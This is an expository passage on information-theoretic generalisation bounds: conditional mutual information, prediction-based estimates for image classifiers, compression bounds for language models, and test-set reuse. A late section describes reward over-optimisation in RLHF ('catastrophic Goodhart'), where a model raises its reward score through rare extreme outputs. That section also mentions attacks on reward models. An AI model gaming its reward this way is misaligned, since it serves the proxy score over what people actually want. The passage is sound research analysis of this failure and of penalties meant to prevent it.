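Evaluated CMI counts only the information in the losses, and a still narrower measure counts only that in the differences $\Delta_i(W)$ between the losses on the two members of each pair. The lower bounds on information in the model do not directly apply to either. In the first problem of Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, the loss differences still reveal nearly every coin, but that example covers only gradient descent.

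In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) proves that accuracy also requires the loss differences to carry information. The result covers linear predictors in the unit ball whose loss combines a smooth convex function of $\langle w,z\rangle$ with a suitable penalty on the size of $w$. One example is logistic regression with a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$. The data are again independent, possibly biased signs, and the dimension must be at least a constant multiple of $n$, far lower than in the earlier constructions.

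The theorem also lets an observer see the loss differences only through Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$. For any learner that reaches excess risk $\varepsilon$ on the whole family of distributions with a sample of the smallest possible order, the information on the worst distribution is

$$\Theta\left(\frac n{1+(\tau/\varepsilon)^2}\right)\text{ bits},$$

where $\Theta$ means that upper and lower bounds of this order both hold. Without noise, the loss differences reveal a number of bits proportional to $n$. Noise of the same size as the excess risk still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The constants are far apart, at about 0.0004 and 6.9 in one example, so the theorem mainly describes growth rates.

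Yueksel illustrates the mechanism with the training mean and the loss $\frac12\|w\|^2-\langle w,z\rangle$. For 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the coin shifts its pair's loss difference up or down by about 0.01. Two other terms add fluctuations of about 0.001 each, so the sign of the difference almost always reveals how the coin landed.

These loss differences are of order $\varepsilon$, although the losses could vary over a range of order 1. Bounds that multiply the square root of the information by this full range therefore stay above a constant on some distribution, while the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. If we instead scale the bound by the typical size of the loss differences, it has the same order as the gap, averaged over a suitable mixture of the distributions. But that typical size is already a bound of the same order without any information term. Likewise, for gradient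 descent, replacing the full range with the actual one fixed the bound but made the information term unnecessary.

The information in the model does not determine how much information the noisy loss differences carry. Yueksel constructs two learners, each sample-optimal for its own loss, whose outputs can be computed from each other and therefore carry the same information. At a noise level of $n^{-2/3}$, the loss differences of one learner carry at most $3n^{1/3}$ bits on every distribution in the family, while those of the other carry at least $n/8$ bits on some distribution. For a million examples, these bounds are 300 and 125,000 bits.

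The theorem also implies that, on this family, a learner with near-optimal sample size cannot satisfy differential privacy with an arbitrarily small privacy parameter unless the definition allows exceptions with probability of at least order $\varepsilon$.

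## What the bounds say about trained neural networks

The lower bounds for accurate learners concern the worst distribution in a family, so a network trained on ordinary photographs might reveal much less about its training data. One way to find out is to train the network many times and measure how much it reveals. Measuring the information in its weights is impractical because they have too many dimensions and, with deterministic training, almost always identify the training set, so each coin in the supersample contributes its full $\log 2$ nats. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) therefore measured the information in the network's predictions in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*.

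### Estimating the information

The experimenter starts with one supersample of $n$ pairs of labelled images, tosses a coin for each pair to select one image, trains the network on the $n$ selected images, and records its predictions on all $2n$. The experimenter then keeps the pairs, tosses new coins and retrains, for a total of $k_2$ training runs. Each pair then has $k_2$ outcomes, each consisting of two predictions and a coin toss. The "plug-in" estimate of mutual information replaces the unknown probabilities in the definition with the observed frequencies. The experimenter repeats the whole procedure for $k_1$ supersamples and averages the results.

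Writing $F_i$ for the two predictions on pair $i$, the bound for a loss in $[0,1]$ is

$$\big|\mathbb E[G]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\tilde Z}\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde Z}(F_i;U_i)}.$$

This is Haghifam and colleagues' bound for single coins with predictions in place of weights, so by the data-processing inequality it is never larger.

The bound depends heavily on how the errors are distributed across images. Suppose that a network makes no training errors and mislabels 5% of new images, so the true gap is 5%. If the errors come from a fixed 5% of hard images, which the network gets right only after training on them, then 9.75% of pairs contain a hard image. Only those pairs reveal anything about their coins, and they reveal them completely, so the bound is 11.5%. If instead every new image has the same 5% chance of an error, each pair reveals a little about its coin, and the bound is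 26%.

Harutyunyan and colleagues give the estimate's bias as of order $1/k_2$ and its variance as of order $(\log k_2)^2/k_2$, plus a term of order $1/k_1$ for the choice of supersamples. The bias is usually upwards, because an estimate of mutual information cannot be negative. With two labels there are four possible pairs of predictions. If all four were common but unrelated to the coin, 30 runs would give an average estimate of about 0.05 nats per pair and a bound of about 0.29, although the correct value is zero. Reducing the bound to 0.03 would take about 3,000 runs.

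This probably explains part of why, in the experiments, the bound is large in the first epochs (passes through the training data) although the gap is tiny. Hellström and Durisi also suggest overestimation as a possible cause.

The experiments can estimate the single-pair quantities that bound the average gap, but not the information about all the coins together, which the tail bounds depend on. With 30 runs, a plug-in estimate cannot exceed $\log30\approx3.4$ nats, whereas with 4,000 training images the true value could be as high as 2,773 nats.

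### Results on image classifiers

Before 2021, the computable information bounds for networks mostly concerned noisy training methods such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to the weights after each gradient step. The noise limits how much information about the training data each step can add, and the chain rule sums these contributions. Negrea and colleagues' bound for SGLD depends on the training settings and on how much the gradients of individual examples vary during training. Because the sum can only grow, the bound keeps rising even after the network has stopped changing meaningfully.

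Harutyunyan and colleagues compared this SGLD bound with their prediction-based bound on two tasks. The first was telling handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST collection, with 4,000 training images and a small convolutional network. The SGLD bound was better up to epoch 12. Test accuracy levelled off after 16 epochs, and from then on the prediction-based bound stayed close to the generalisation gap while the SGLD bound climbed to very high values. The second task was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a ResNet-50 network pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. There the SGLD bound was far worse after a single epoch.

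They also applied their bound to ordinary training, where the weight-based bounds are infinite or trivial. On the MNIST task they fixed the random seed, which makes training deterministic. They used 150 runs for each sample size (five supersamples with 30 splits each). The bound was already non-trivial with 75 training images. Widening the network from about 200,000 parameters to 3 million hardly changed the results, and with 4,000 images the wide network had a gap of about 1%.

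| CIFAR-10 with 20,000 training images | Average gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training, one epoch, SGLD bound from weights | about 2% | about 45% |
| Noisy training, one epoch, bound from predictions | about 2% | about 10% |
| Ordinary training, 40 epochs, bound from predictions | 5% | 16% |

The last figure lies between the 11.5% and 26% of the two idealised cases above. Both prediction-based figures come from 40 training runs on a single supersample, so they do not show how much the result would vary with another set of images.

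Later work tightened the bounds by comparing the errors more carefully and by discarding more of the information. Take a network with no training errors and a 1% chance of mislabelling any new image. The losses on a pair carry 0.0069 nats of information about its coin. From this, the square-root bound limits the test error to 11.8%, Hellström and Durisi's bound based on two coin-flip distributions limits it to 1.4%, and the bound for algorithms with no training errors limits it to exactly 1%. Hellström and Durisi computed all three bounds on the MNIST task. The last was the tightest for 75, 250 and 1,000 training images, where every network fitted its data perfectly. With 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so it no longer applied.

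In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023), Wang and Mao reduced the two losses on a pair to a single number, such as their difference. In *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024), they traced the looseness of the square-root bounds to terms that can vanish as $n$ grows, which earlier proofs had ignored. Some of the resulting bounds contain the average gap on the right-hand side. Papers that plot these bounds label them "oracle" bounds, because evaluating them requires already knowing the gap.

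### A bound that equals the gap

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, removed the looseness altogether. Let $d(p\|q)$ be the divergence between coins with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of heads. The binary Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two error rates with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p\|q)=\tfrac12d(p\|m)+\tfrac12d(q\|m).$$

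For the 0–1 loss, the result is the case of Lu and colleagues' equality in which the algorithm trains on half of the supersample. The mutual information between a single loss and its pair's coin then equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expected training error and the expected true error. If the true error is at least as large as the training error, this equation has one solution, which is the true error. In the 1% example, this information is 0.0035 nats and the solution is 1%.

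Dong and colleagues first round losses between 0 and 1 at random, so that a loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This keeps the average the same but removes most of the identifying detail. In the first gradient-descent problem from Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, shifted so that the loss lies between 0 and 1, a training example has a loss of 0.9 and a new one almost always has a loss of 1. The exact loss contains nearly all the information about the coin, or 0.69 nats. After random rounding, only 0.035 nats remain, and the bound equals the true gap.

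They tested the result on three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on artificial Gaussian data | 50 to 200 | 5,000 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST, 4 against 9 | 75 to 4,000 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 80 |

The paper presents the results only as curves, and the computed bound coincides with the measured gap in all of them. The two also coincide on MNIST when the experimenters randomly flip up to 15% of the labels, which causes much more overfitting. To reduce the estimation error, they pool the outcomes of all pairs into one tally instead of estimating each pair separately.

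For the 0–1 loss, this tally amounts to the measured training and test errors. The calculation converts them into an amount of information and back, so we should expect the curves to coincide. The theorem establishes which information matters for the average gap, and Lu and colleagues place it at the tight end of a sequence that runs from predictions through losses and loss differences to randomly rounded losses. But the theorem does not predict the test error from the training data.

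### One finished network and a held-out test set

All these computed bounds limit the gap between training and true error, averaged over training sets and the randomness of training. Dong and colleagues leave exactly tight high-probability bounds to future work. If a network's training error never exceeds its true error, Markov's inequality converts a bound on the average gap into a tail bound, but a weak one. The 16% bound on CIFAR-10 would limit the probability of a gap above 50 percentage points to 32%. Even the exact average of 5% only shows that at most half of the runs have a gap above 10 points.

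Anyone able to compute the bound can already get a better guarantee from held-out data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each run trains on 20,000 labelled images and leaves out the other 20,000, which can serve as a test set. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true error of that one network within 0.96 percentage points of its test error, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only widens the margin to 1.9 points, because the margin depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$. This guarantee requires no retraining and holds however much the network has memorised.

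A test set uses up labelled data and does not explain why a network generalises. Information bounds are more useful for explaining generalisation. For example, they can show that a network with millions of parameters can still depend only weakly on most of its training images. The computed versions save no data, since their supersamples contain twice as many labelled examples as the training set.

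### Using the test set to choose a model

The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen without the test set. Suppose that a team has 10,000 test images and compares 1,000 finished networks on them. By the union bound, the 95% margin for all the networks at once is 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single one. If all 1,000 have a true error of 50% and err independently, the best will look about 1.6 points better than it is. Russo and Zou's inequality limits this bias to

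$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;X)},$$

where $W$ is the chosen network, $X$ is the list of test scores, and $\sigma$ is 0.005 for 10,000 images. The information is at most $\log1000$, so the bias is at most 1.9 points. Both are close to zero if one network is clearly better than the rest.

The case is harder when a team uses earlier test results to design later models. For example, a team might start with 1,000 classifiers that guess yes or no at random. The team learns only whether each one scores above 50% on the test set, reverses the answers of those that do not, and combines all of them by majority vote. The vote will score about 60% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The margin of 2.3 points does not apply to the vote, because the vote was not one of the 1,000 original classifiers. The team used the test results to choose it from $2^{1000}$ possible votes.

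Each result can change what the team tries next, so a fixed list of models describes this kind of work poorly. Mutual-information bounds don't need such a list, which is why they suited the problem of reused data, where the approach began. The 1,000 yes-or-no answers the team received carry at most 693 nats of information about the test set, so the bias of anything it builds from them is at most 19 percentage points.

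### Language models

Estimating information as in the image experiments would mean training a large language model from scratch dozens of times. The bounds that people have computed for such models rest on compression instead, which is a special case of PAC-Bayes. Fix a code in advance, and give a model whose compressed description takes $b$ bits a prior probability of $2^{-b}$. For a loss in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

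$$L_\mu(w)\le L_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{b\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses a union bound that assigns each model a share $2^{-b}$ of the failure probability. The resulting bound applies to a single trained model, needs no test data, and depends on the failure probability only through the logarithm of its inverse.

The difficulty is that $b$ is large. Seven billion parameters at 4 bits each take 28 billion bits, so a margin of 0.1 would require about 970 billion independent training documents. With a description of one million bits, 35 million documents are enough. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors obtained the first non-trivial bounds for pretrained language models by training models of about the size of GPT-2 in a form that compresses extremely well. They later obtained bounds for models with 70 billion parameters by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents.

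In each case the guarantee applies to the compressed model, which may perform worse than the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, write that earlier non-trivial bounds for neural networks from PAC-Bayes and mutual information often require strong assumptions and extensive changes to the model, such as compression or rounding. They propose bounds for the trained model as it is.

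### Rewards with heavy tails

Information arguments also apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of building a language model. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn a higher reward. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the adjusted model close to the original. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) points out that this objective has the same form as the one that defines the Gibbs algorithm, with the original model as the prior.

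The usual inequalities require sub-Gaussian losses or rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers rewards whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls only like $e^{-t^\theta}$. Gaussian tails correspond to $\theta=2$, and for $\theta<1$ the exponential moments used in the Donsker–Varadhan argument do not exist.

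The main example is again a selection problem, with $m$ candidates whose scores are pure noise. With probability $1/\log m$ the selector picks the candidate with the highest score, and otherwise it picks one at random. The mutual information between choice and scores never exceeds 1 nat. For $\theta=1/2$, where a score has mean 2 and standard deviation 4.47, the average excess of the selected score over that mean is as follows.

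| Candidates | Mutual information in nats | Average excess | Limit for sub-Gaussian scores with $\sigma=4.47$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 0.74 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.84 | 28.8 | 5.8 |

With heavy tails, the excess grows without limit while the mutual information stays bounded. Low mutual information therefore no longer guarantees a small average bias, which is all it guaranteed without heavy tails.

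The same thing can happen to a penalised language model. Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$ under the original model. If an adjusted model gives an answer with a reward of at least one million once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 100, but the divergence from the original model is only about 0.1 nats. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

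Their remedy is to limit the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the density ratio and so penalises rare, extreme changes much more heavily. At order 2, the adjusted model in the example is more than 980 nats from the original. For any order $r>1$ they prove that the average reward can rise by at most

$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big(D_r+c\big)^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

where $D_r$ is the Rényi divergence of the adjusted model from the original, $C$ is the scale of the reward, and $c$ depends only on $r$ and $\theta$. They derive a similar limit for the method of generating $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, where the reward grows at most like $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$.

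These bounds are finite but very loose. The formula does not fall to zero even when the two models are identical. In a two-dimensional test problem with $\theta=1/2$, a refined version gives about 72 for a quantity whose true value is 0.18, while the classical method gives 832 and the ordinary information bound is infinite. The theorem also limits only the rise in the reward model's score, so it does not show that people will like the answers. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, the authors report that Rényi penalties kept that score closer to a more trusted one than the Kullback–Leibler penalty did.

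### Independence, distribution and loss

The bounds on the generalisation gap assume independent examples, but real collections often contain near-copies. If 10,000 test images are 1,000 images in ten versions each, the 95% margin is 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Copies shared between the training and test sets are a bigger problem. A network that has memorised a training image will also do well on its copy in the test set, so the measured gap shrinks. The information shrinks too, because an observer can no longer tell which of the two images the network was trained on. The computed bound and the test result would then match, but both would be too optimistic. Hellström and Durisi write that it is unclear how far the independence assumption can be relaxed. For language models, the tokens in a document depend on one another. The token-based bounds allow for this, but they concern predicting the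 next token in contexts that occur in the training text, not in new documents.

The second assumption is that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A spam filter that always looks for one fixed word has no information about its training set and an expected gap of zero. If spammers stop using the word, it fails anyway. For a loss in $[0,1]$, a change of distribution from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ can raise the error by up to

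$$\sqrt{D(\mu'\|\mu)/2},$$

which is 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02 nats per example. This term does not shrink with more training data. A test set has the same weakness if it comes from the old distribution, but it is possible to collect a new one from the place where the model will be used. Information about the old training set offers no such option.

Finally, bounds computed from losses, like all those based on evaluated CMI, limit only the average of the chosen loss. A model with a low error rate may still make its errors where they do the most harm, and a bound on next-token prediction does not limit how often a language model gives false or harmful answers. An average over inputs also does not show which individual predictions to trust. For that, Simeone and Romano recommend conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to give each prediction a set of answers that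 contains the correct one with a chosen probability. In the basic method, that probability is also an average over inputs, and the held-out examples must also resemble the new ones.
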